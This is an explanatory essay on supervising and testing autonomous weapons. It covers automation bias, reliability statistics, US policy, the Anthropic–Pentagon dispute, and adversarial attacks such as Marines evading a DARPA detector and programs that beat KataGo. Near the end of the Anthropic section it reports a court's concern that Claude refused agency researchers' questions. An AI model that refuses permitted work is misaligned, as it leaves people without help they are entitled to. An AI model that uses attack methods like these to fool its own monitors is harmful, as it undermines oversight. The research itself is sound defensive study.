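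Whether Aegis would have shot down the airliner without a crew depends on its rules. It would have held fire if it was set to shoot only at descending aircraft, because the computer had the right altitude, but not if it was set to shoot at any unidentified aircraft that came within ten miles and ignored warnings. The captain had also helped create the danger by taking the ship into Iranian waters to pursue the speedboats. Waiting would have put less at risk if nobody had been aboard.

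### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, the computer for a Soviet network of early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The system's designers had been proud that a computer, rather than a person, assessed such signals. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the command centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false, and he was right. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to start with only five missiles and that ground radars had not confirmed any.

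It is far from certain that this decision prevented a mistaken retaliation, although the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* repeats the popular view that it did. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three more command centres would have assessed it. What is known of Soviet plans suggests that the country's leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before retaliating. On a warning alone, they would probably have done no more than issue a preliminary order to raise their forces' readiness.

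Nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack. Without a person at his post, the same false alarm would have reached them with no sign that anyone doubted it. This is good evidence that a person can catch an error the computer missed, but weaker evidence that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. It is also a single case, and famous because he was right. An officer equally ready to dismiss a computer's warning might have dismissed a real one.

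### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Accidents do not show how often people defer to machines, because nobody investigates the cases in which someone defers and the machine is right.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave more than 500 people simulated control of an armed drone. Each person saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared unmarked, and the person had to say whether it showed an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion, and the person could reconsider. When the robot disagreed, people usually reversed their choice. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time and their final answers only about half the time.

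The volunteers had only glimpsed the pictures and could not look again, so they had some reason to trust a second opinion they believed was competent. A supervisor with a live video feed might do better, but a much older experiment suggests that better information is not enough by itself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer that announced important events. The students knew that the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to announce an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

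Knowing more about AI may help people judge its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly reluctant to take its advice. People who knew a little trusted it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew most.

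However, these were members of the public rather than operators. In a 2010 research review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions did not prevent it. The two findings are compatible if understanding a machine's weaknesses reduces the bias but does not remove it. None of the experiments measured trained crews in combat, so their percentages are not error rates for a Patriot battery.

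### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why a supervisor's job gets harder as machines improve. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which are usually the hardest and least predictable. They also ask people to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

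Bainbridge gave several reasons why people would do this badly. Even a motivated person starts to miss things after about half an hour of watching a screen on which almost nothing happens. Skill fades without practice, and an operator who rarely controls the system gets little. When the machine fails, something unusual is happening, so the operator needs more skill than normal but has less because of the automation. Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually learned to run it by hand, and that their successors would never have that experience.

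Another problem is that designers often install a computer because it decides faster, or from more data, than a person can. A supervisor then cannot check each decision in real time and can judge only whether the result looks reasonable.

The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the Patriot described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The usual remedy is practice in simulators, but Hawley points out that training people for the extreme situations in which they have to step in is hard.

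People are also more likely to miss errors when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Suppose these rates applied to a person reviewing 1,000 proposed attacks. The reviewer would miss 35 errors if 500 of the attacks were wrong, and three if an improved machine got only ten wrong. The improved machine would still be much safer, but the reviewer would catch a smaller share of its errors.

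### Too many targets to review

In combat, a supervisor may have too much to do rather than too little. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes Avengers, a Ukrainian AI system that searches video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Avengers does not fire weapons, and people still confirm the targets. The article warns that exhausted analysts may approve recommendations they have no time to examine.

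The figure does not prove that this happens. If one analyst were always on duty, each identification would get about 50 seconds. Spending five minutes on each would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 people working 40 hours each. An army could staff that, although Ukraine is very short of soldiers and the targets would not arrive at an even pace. The article does not report how long analysts spend on each target or how often they reject one, which would show more about the quality of the supervision than the total does.

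### When a supervisor makes a difference

The cases and experiments suggest that a supervisor has to meet five conditions to stop a wrong attack.

*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) describes a fictional American destroyer whose crew has turned off the firing key for a peacetime mission and has less than five seconds' warning of supersonic missiles. A real missile at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second, so the crew's only useful decisions are those it made before the attack, such as which setting to use.

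**Independent information.** A supervisor who sees only the machine's conclusion can do little more than repeat it. When the USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet in 2024, its identification system was not working and its data link had been unreliable for weeks. According to The War Zone, the ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before the shootdown. Several human sources may not be independent of one another either. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. Ramos authorised fire, which wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks an AI system that flagged contradictions might have helped. In close ground combat, where an enemy hides among civilians, Ramos would still leave the decision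 to a person.

The Army changed its training after 2003 and now teaches Patriot crews to question the system's identifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not lengthened the training much and that crews still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

A supervisor needs a control that stops the attack in time, and the right to use it without asking permission. The Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. Petrov could only advise his superiors, which was enough because they had time to listen.

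Operators need to be willing to distrust the machine, but only in some situations. Hawley warns that operators who trust the system too little during a heavy missile attack can be overwhelmed and let missiles through. Operators have to learn from experience which situations the machine handles badly.

A supervisor has to meet all five conditions at once, so moderate weaknesses add up. Suppose that someone has an 80% chance of meeting each condition, given that they have met the others. The chance of stopping a wrong attack is then

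0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%.

Raising every chance to 95% would increase this to 77%. If any one chance is zero, the result is zero.

In that case the supervisor is only nominal. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado came close to this. They had about a minute to decide, almost no independent information, and training that had taught them to trust the system. Hawley writes that officials often consider the requirement for human control met if there is a "warm body" at the console, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Removing the supervisor from such a weapon would make little difference to the number of wrong attacks.

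A nominal supervisor can even make a weapon less safe, if engineers accept a weaker automatic check or commanders allow a wider search because they expect a person to catch the mistakes. Militaries could test that expectation by inserting false targets into operators' screens during exercises, as airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether screeners notice. If the operators approve nearly all of the false targets, planners should calculate the weapon's damage potential as if it had no supervisor.

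## Whether high reliability can be shown before the weapons are used

When nobody can supervise a weapon, a defence ministry has to judge its reliability from evidence gathered before launch. Tests reveal common faults quickly but cannot easily rule out rare ones. A weapon that wrongly attacks once in 10,000 encounters on average has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a wrong attack.

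### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the weapon fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually ask how large p could be before a clean run became a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. So about 30,000 clean trials support a claim of "under one in 10,000", and about 3 million support "under one in a million", roughly the rate the invented air defence weapon at the start needed. One or two failures along the way raise the requirement:

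| Failures seen | Trials needed for "under 1 in 10,000" | Trials needed for "under 1 in a million" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 1 | 47,000 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 63,000 | 6.3 million |

A test range that ran 20 realistic trials a day, 250 days a year, would need six years for 30,000 trials and 600 years for 3 million.

Many failures come from conditions that last a whole flight, such as haze or a badly fitted sensor, so the objects a weapon sees on one flight are not separate trials for those failures. If a weapon makes 300 flights without such a failure and passes 100 vehicles on each, the flights count as about 300 trials rather than 30,000, and they support only the claim that these failures occur on fewer than one flight in 100. Flying many copies at once adds little evidence about a fault they share, because the copies would fail together. To show that a fault shared by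 a fleet of 200 drones appears in fewer than one operation in 1,000, a military would need 3,000 clean operations in varied conditions, even if it flew all 200 drones each time.

Engineers often want software that controls aircraft to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing takes 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 computers running day and night. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that life-testing, which means running a system and counting its failures, cannot establish rates this low.

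One possible shortcut is to extrapolate reliability from how quickly bugs disappear during development, but this still requires far too much testing. Another is to multiply the failure rates of several separately written programs. This works only if the programs fail independently, and showing that they do takes about as much testing as the whole system would.

Their result is about measuring reliability, not achieving it. A program may be reliable enough to fail only once in a billion hours, but nobody can learn this by running it. Most weapons don't need to be that reliable, so showing that they are reliable enough is less hopeless than it is for an airliner. A large, lengthy test programme could show a failure rate of one in 10,000, but live trials alone could not show a rate of one in a million.

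Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. If the only evidence about a system is that it has run for some period without failing, it has about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. A drone might complete 1,000 hours of flight tests without failing. A fleet of 200 on eight-hour patrols would fly 1,600 hours on its first day, so on the test evidence alone, the fleet would have less than a 50% chance of finishing that day without a failure.

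### Why clean trials may not carry over to war

The rule of three holds only if the trials are a fair sample of what the weapon will meet. Suppose that 1% of the scenes in a war are of a kind that never appeared on the range, and that the weapon attacks wrongly in 5% of them. It will make one wrong attack per 2,000 encounters, even if it passed 30,000 trials without a mistake. More trials on the same range would increase the testers' confidence but would not lower this error rate.

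Even small differences between test and use can matter. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for image-recognition programs, following the procedure behind a well-known older set as closely as they could. They took the new pictures from the same website and did not try to fool the programs, but accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original set.

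In war, enemies try to deceive autonomous weapons. They also watch which attacks succeed and change how they move, hide and transmit. Even without deliberate deception, these changes make the test sample out of date, so test results become less accurate after the first day of fighting.

Software updates cause a different problem because, strictly speaking, the old trials tested the old program. If programmers change the target-recognition software every month, a test range that runs 20 trials a day will complete about 420 between updates, enough to support only a claim that the failure rate is under one in 140. Engineers can replay recorded sensor data through the new version in a few hours and catch many new mistakes, but the recordings cover only situations that came up on earlier flights.

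Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that most AI systems are static, meaning they learn from fixed data before anyone uses them. A system that keeps learning in service changes without an update. Certification shows that a weapon met certain requirements under certain conditions at one point in time, so it no longer describes a weapon that has kept learning. An enemy can also use camouflage or electronic warfare to distort what the weapon learns from.

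This warning applies to future designs, since the drone attacks that Areej describes did not involve learning in the field. A military can also avoid the problem fairly easily by collecting data in combat, retraining the software at home, testing it, and sending out a frozen version. But the weapon would then adapt more slowly, and fast adaptation is the reason for wanting a weapon that learns. If 200 drones each learned separately, they would be less likely to share one fault, but no test result would apply to any of them.

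### Getting more from fewer live trials

Supporters of building reliability in before launch have four main replies. Each can reduce the number of live trials a military needs, but none refutes the arithmetic.

A simulator that runs 100 encounters a second can run 3 million in a little over eight hours. Testers can also reduce the number of trials by concentrating on difficult cases. If every failure happens in the hardest 1% of scenes, an overall failure rate of one in a million corresponds to one in 10,000 within those scenes, and 30,000 trials are enough instead of 3 million. This works only if testers are right about which scenes are hard and how often they occur. The result is also a failure rate in the simulator, and only live trials can show how far the simulator differs from real conditions. Simulation is therefore much better at finding faults than at showing that none remain. Engineers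 can investigate a wrong attack that occurs in simulation, but a run without failures may only mean that the simulator omitted a condition that causes them, such as smoke.

**Staged fielding.** A military can start with uses where a mistake does little harm and move to riskier ones as the weapon's record grows. It can also fly the weapon over real traffic with its warhead disabled and record what it would have attacked, much as an Aegis crew tries out its rules in a new area. Every such "attack" in peacetime is a mistake, so errors are easy to count. If 50 weapons each passed 200 objects a day, they would log 3 million encounters in 300 days. Robotaxi companies have gathered evidence on a similar scale by driving. However, peacetime traffic includes no jamming, burning vehicles or fleeing crowds, and it can't show whether the weapon would recognise a real enemy.

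If an earlier weapon with nearly the same seeker has a long record without failures, it would be wasteful to ignore that record when assessing a new one. In the best case, 20,000 relevant old trials and 10,000 new ones count as 30,000. But it is hard to decide which old trials are relevant. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, which made a number too large for the software to store, and the first Ariane 5 destroyed itself less than a minute after launch in 1996.

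Narrow operating limits make a weapon easier to test and give it fewer chances to fail. A weapon that searches one patch of sea has to be tested on fewer kinds of scene, so the trials can resemble its real use. The weapon in the earlier example, which examined 12 civilian vehicles per mission, would make a wrong attack in about one mission in 800 if its failure rate were one in 10,000. A commander might accept that risk, and 30,000 trials could support that failure rate. However, the evidence covers the weapon only inside those limits. If the front line moves or the weather worsens, the commander has to keep the weapon on the ground or use it without evidence that it is reliable in the new conditions.

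Narrow limits on the weapon's use look like the strongest of the four methods because only they make the claim of high reliability easier to prove. Software proofs can then show that the weapon will stay within its limits, though not that it will recognise its targets. All four methods help much less with a weapon meant to operate across a whole battlefield.

### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, sets no maximum failure rate. The January 2023 version requires testing "to a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement, and makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Leaving the number open is reasonable, since a taser and a bomber need different limits, but no one can tell from the directive alone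 whether 3,000 trials without a failure are enough.

A fully autonomous weapon that uses lethal force has to pass two reviews by senior officials. Before formal development, they check that the design limits the time and area of attacks, accounts for risks to things that are not targets, and has a realistic test plan. Before fielding, they check that the weapon has met the policy's requirements for realistic tests, monitoring and quick software correction. The monitoring has to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.

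The directive exempts some weapons from these reviews, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised ones that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks. It doesn't cover mines or cyber weapons. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. This rule addresses the Ariane problem, though someone still has to decide which differences are substantial.

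The directive requires any change made after a weapon's first operational tests to be tested to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. It also calls for AI that programmers can retrain rapidly on new data, which makes the testing requirement harder to meet because quick corrections leave less time for tests. Checking only the critical safety features is a sensible compromise if those features are simple, such as a geographic limit, but less so if safety depends on recognising a target correctly.

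The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing rules. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell the congressional defense committees about any such waiver within 30 days, including the reason and expected duration. The reviews are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much evidence the reviewers demand. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon.

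The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation does much of the independent checking. The director's office approves test plans for major weapons and judges the results, while the armed services run most of the tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive). It had been overseeing more than 200 programmes, so each remaining person would cover an average of at least four. Weapons still need as many trials as before, but the order leaves fewer people outside the programme to notice when the trials are too easy, at a time when autonomous weapons are making that harder to judge.

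### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered an update to the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing military AI within 120 days and, if Congress provides the money, an AI test range.

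The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions". It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Trials without failures can support a claim of reliability in this sense but provide little evidence of robustness. The memorandum requires military AI to have both and to be controllable, meaning that someone or something can monitor it and take corrective action. A weapon out of radio contact during its flight would meet the last requirement only if an onboard monitor counts.

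Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, doubted that 90 days was enough time. In a letter that June, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger accidents in "hastily fielded systems". Officials could use an annual review to update the rules with what they learn from failures, but they could equally use it to loosen the rules.

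Rules for weapons that shoot down drones are one example of faster approval. A department memorandum reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* directs officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to reuse earlier test data for comparable decisions. They may give interim or conditional approval when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable, and need not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use. Much of this is statistically sound, because repeating an identical test wastes time. The risk is that officials may judge decisions comparable too readily, because they must justify every refusal in writing but not every approval.

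### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, publicly disagreed about reliability. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

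Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not object to fully autonomous weapons in principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, he wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, is "simply not reliable enough" to power them and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. After Hegseth announced on 27 February that the Pentagon would blacklist the company, Anthropic gave the same reason in *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026).

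The Pentagon's public reply was mostly about who decides. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department did not want to use AI to develop weapons "that operate without human involvement" (San Mateo Daily Journal, *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*). But it would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). Two months later, the revised targeting doctrine raised the possibility of completely autonomous systems.

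Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, came closer to addressing reliability. In a podcast reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said the military was working out different levels of autonomy for different levels of risk. He gave the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond. He argued that an automatic defence would carry little risk because it would be in space and aiming at something coming for it. Another example was a laser that shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are asleep. Michael said Anthropic offered exceptions for some of these cases, but he could not predict every use for the next 20 years and did not want a list of exceptions. Anthropic disputes parts of this account.

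These are good examples of narrow limits. There are few civilians in space, so a defence there can be safe with a much higher error rate than a drone over a town. A rule of "any lawful use" would also allow a general-purpose model to choose targets in the town, and these examples do not show that it could do so safely.

Anthropic fears that a model will attack the wrong target, while the Pentagon fears that it will refuse to act. Michael wanted "a reliable, steady partner" that would not back out midway. Both outcomes count as failures under the department's own definition, which requires a weapon to avoid unintended engagements and still carry out its mission. In their statements, neither side gave a failure rate for any model in any weapon or said what rate would be acceptable.

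The courts have not settled the technical question either. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence for this concern was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use.

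The majority found the Pentagon's concern reasonable, but did not find that Claude was reliable enough to run a weapon. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

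### How consistently current AI performs

Amodei's claim is about general-purpose models, and researchers have begun to measure how consistent these are, sometimes by giving a model the same task several times. In 2024 Shunyu Yao and colleagues did this with simulated customer-service tasks in a test called τ-bench. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. If its failures had fallen at random across the tasks, it would have completed only about 2% all eight times. So it handled some tasks dependably and others erratically, and a user who knew which were which could have relied on it much more.

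In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 14 models for consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of their mistakes. They found that large recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The study supports Amodei only indirectly because it used office-style tasks. It also dates from February, the month of his statement, and newer models may do better.

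However, no ordinary benchmark could show that the opposite view is correct. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 500 questions shows only that the error rate is below about 0.6%, which is 6,000 times a rate of one in a million.

Most weapons that recognise targets use vision programs much smaller than language models, trained on a few kinds of object and compact enough for a drone's computer. These programs cannot misread or refuse instructions, and testers can describe their task precisely, but they are less reliable in unfamiliar scenes. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the Pentagon's Maven system did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Maven passes its findings to people, and its software has changed since, but a test programme run in summer would miss problems like the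 effect of snow.

Figures from Ukraine look better, but they measure how well drones follow and hit a target that a pilot has already chosen. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that AI guidance in the last stretch of flight raised drones' hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. A drone with that hit rate could still be very bad at telling an army truck from a farmer's.

In 2021, *Defense One* described an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles that did well on images taken from an oblique angle. When testers gave it images from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence scores indicated 90% accuracy. People reviewing its output could discover the discrepancy by checking the images, but a weapon that used the same scores to decide when to hold fire would have attacked.

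## Whether a weapon can be predictable to its users and unpredictable to its enemies

Testing helps users learn what a weapon will do and when it will fail, but an enemy who learns the same things can exploit them. If a drone always searches a valley from north to south, the enemy can put a gun at the southern end. Scharre calls this behavioural hacking, because the enemy manipulates the machine through its predictable reactions without breaking into its software.

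According to Scharre, controlling an autonomous system involves predicting its behaviour and correcting it when it goes wrong. Users of a fully autonomous weapon have to rely on prediction alone, so it is a serious problem if a weapon that its users can predict is also predictable to the enemy.

### What users need to know in advance

Users of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). They can accept this if they would have approved every attack the weapon might make. So they need to predict what kinds of attack it might make, but not exactly which one it will make.

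| Feature | Do users need to know it? | What an enemy could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted types of target | Yes | Disguise real targets |
| Limits on area and time | Yes | Wait outside them |
| Conditions in which it fails | Yes | Create those conditions |
| Route within the area | Usually not | Set an ambush |
| Moment of attack | Usually not | Take cover at the right time |
| Choice among permitted targets | Usually not | Draw fire towards the least valuable one |

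The answers depend on the mission. If friendly helicopters share the airspace, for example, their pilots need to know the drone's route too.

It is logically possible for a weapon to be predictable to its users and unpredictable to its enemies. A commander can know that a weapon will attack only warships, only in one stretch of sea and only before noon, even though nobody knows which warship it will attack first. Designers can achieve this by fixing the limits and letting the weapon choose at random within them.

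Users can also rely on settings that only they know, such as the codes that friendly aircraft transmit to identify themselves. An enemy who understands exactly how the system works may still be unable to imitate a friendly aircraft without the current code. But secret settings have to reach everyone on the users' side, and the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had not loaded one set of identification codes.

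### Guarding two routes

An example from game theory shows why a random choice can help even against a well-informed enemy. Suppose a weapon can guard only one of two routes each night, and always stops an attacker on the route it guards. The defender loses 3 if an attacker gets through on route A, and 1 if on route B. If the weapon always guards A, an attacker who knows this takes B, and the defender loses 1.

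Now suppose that the weapon guards A with probability p and makes a new random choice each night. An attacker on route A gets through with probability 1 − p, so the average loss is 3(1 − p). On route B the average loss is p. The attacker will pick whichever route does more damage, so the defender does best by making the two equal:

3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 3/4.

The average loss is then 0.75 on either route.

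| Share of nights guarding A | Average loss if attacker takes A | Average loss if attacker takes B | Loss against an attacker who knows the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Even an attacker who knows the odds, the costs and the program that makes the choice cannot do better than 0.75, as long as the result of each night's draw stays secret.

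If it does not stay secret, the random plan can be worse than a fixed one. Suppose that scouts always see which route the weapon is guarding before the attack. The attacker then takes the other route, and the average loss is

3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5.

The defender would have lost only 1 by always guarding A. The two plans are equally good if the scouts discover the weapon's position a third of the time, and always guarding A is better if they discover it more often.

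The average also leaves out the risk of a large loss. Under the random plan, an attacker who takes route A gets through on one night in four and does the full damage of 3. A defender who could not survive that loss might prefer the certain loss of 1.

Users don't need to know which of two routes a weapon will randomly choose, as long as both are acceptable and the weapon follows the same limits on each. But they need evidence that it is reliable on both, and a clean record on route A is not enough if route B passes a village.

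Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using this method in 2007. A program called ARMOR, developed by Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California, drew up random schedules for vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols in the terminals. It gave more protection to places where an attack would do more damage, and it assumed that attackers had watched the patrols long enough to learn how likely each place was to be guarded. The US Federal Air Marshal Service later used a related program to decide which flights to protect.

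These schedules show that organisations can use the mathematics in daily operations. They are weaker evidence that the mathematics helps stop attacks, because attacks on airports are too rare to measure the difference easily. The program decided only where officers went, and the officers still judged whether someone was dangerous. A fully autonomous weapon would have to make that judgement too.

### When the enemy knows the weapon's failures better

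Flying a weapon on random routes does not hide flaws in how it identifies targets, because a weapon that mistakes farm machinery for tanks will do so on any route. If only the enemy has discovered this flaw, the enemy can predict the weapon's mistakes but its users cannot.

An American experiment showed how quickly people can find such flaws. Squad X, a programme at the research agency DARPA, gave infantry squads AI and autonomous machines to help them make decisions in combat. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) described a field test with Marines in California. *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) retells a story from Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, in which Marines needed only a day to find ways past the programme's detection system.

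HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* reports that eight Marines fooled a system that had learned to detect people walking. They did this by disguising how they moved. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and another two approached under a cardboard box, giggling audibly. A human guard would presumably have found a moving box with laughter coming from it suspicious.

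The story comes from one witness and concerns an experimental system. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that detection exceeded expectations in the next experiment, which took place in a far more challenging environment. That is a fair reply, because such trials are meant to find flaws before an enemy does. But the better result does not show how well the system would have detected Marines who had another day to think of new tricks.

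The Marines made the machine miss people it should have detected. In a weapon, that error would cause a failed mission but not an unintended engagement. An enemy could do more harm by making friendly vehicles or civilian objects look like targets. Scharre expects enemies to have strong incentives to turn autonomous weapons against the side using them. A soldier given the coordinates of their own base as a target would probably assume a mistake, but a weapon would reject them only if its designers had built in a check. That check could be a fixed list of forbidden places, though such a list would not protect a moving friendly convoy.

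### Beating superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides a cleaner test of whether great skill protects a machine from deception. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Their program practised against KataGo and learned whatever made KataGo lose, without being trained to play Go well in general.

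The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting, yet it lost to amateur human players. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Its best-known method was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo treated the stones as safe until it was too late to save them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play. Pelrine said a human player would have easily spotted the danger.

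The method also worked against other superhuman programs that the attacker had never practised against. An enemy might likewise develop a deception using its own recognition software and find that it also works on the weapon's. Keeping the weapon's software secret would then protect it less than its users expected.

KataGo's developers trained it on examples of the attack, but the underlying weakness remained. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences:

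- They had KataGo practise from positions that earlier attacks had produced.
- They trained an attacker and a defender in turn over several rounds, so that the defender could learn from each new attack.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

Some of the defences stopped attacks the researchers already knew about, but none stopped newly trained attackers, which still won most of their games. Many of the new attacks were variations on the ring, so the defended programs had learned to recognise particular examples of it but not the general pattern.

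A robust program should have been easier to build for Go than for a battlefield. The rules of Go never change, the program receives the exact position of every stone, and its average play is far better than any person's. A weapon has to identify objects through smoke with imperfect sensors. But the attackers in these studies could play against their target as often as they liked, and an enemy in war would usually have much less practice. The studies are strong evidence that good average performance does not prevent exploitable failures, but they do not show how often an enemy would find one in a weapon.

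### Defences since the Go studies

Researchers have made slow progress in protecting image-recognition programs. A standard test lets an attacker make small changes to each pixel of a picture. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that their best program was right about 94% of the time on ordinary pictures and 74% of the time on altered ones, the latter a record at the time. They estimated that people would score about 90% on the altered pictures, partly because some changes made the correct answer unclear.

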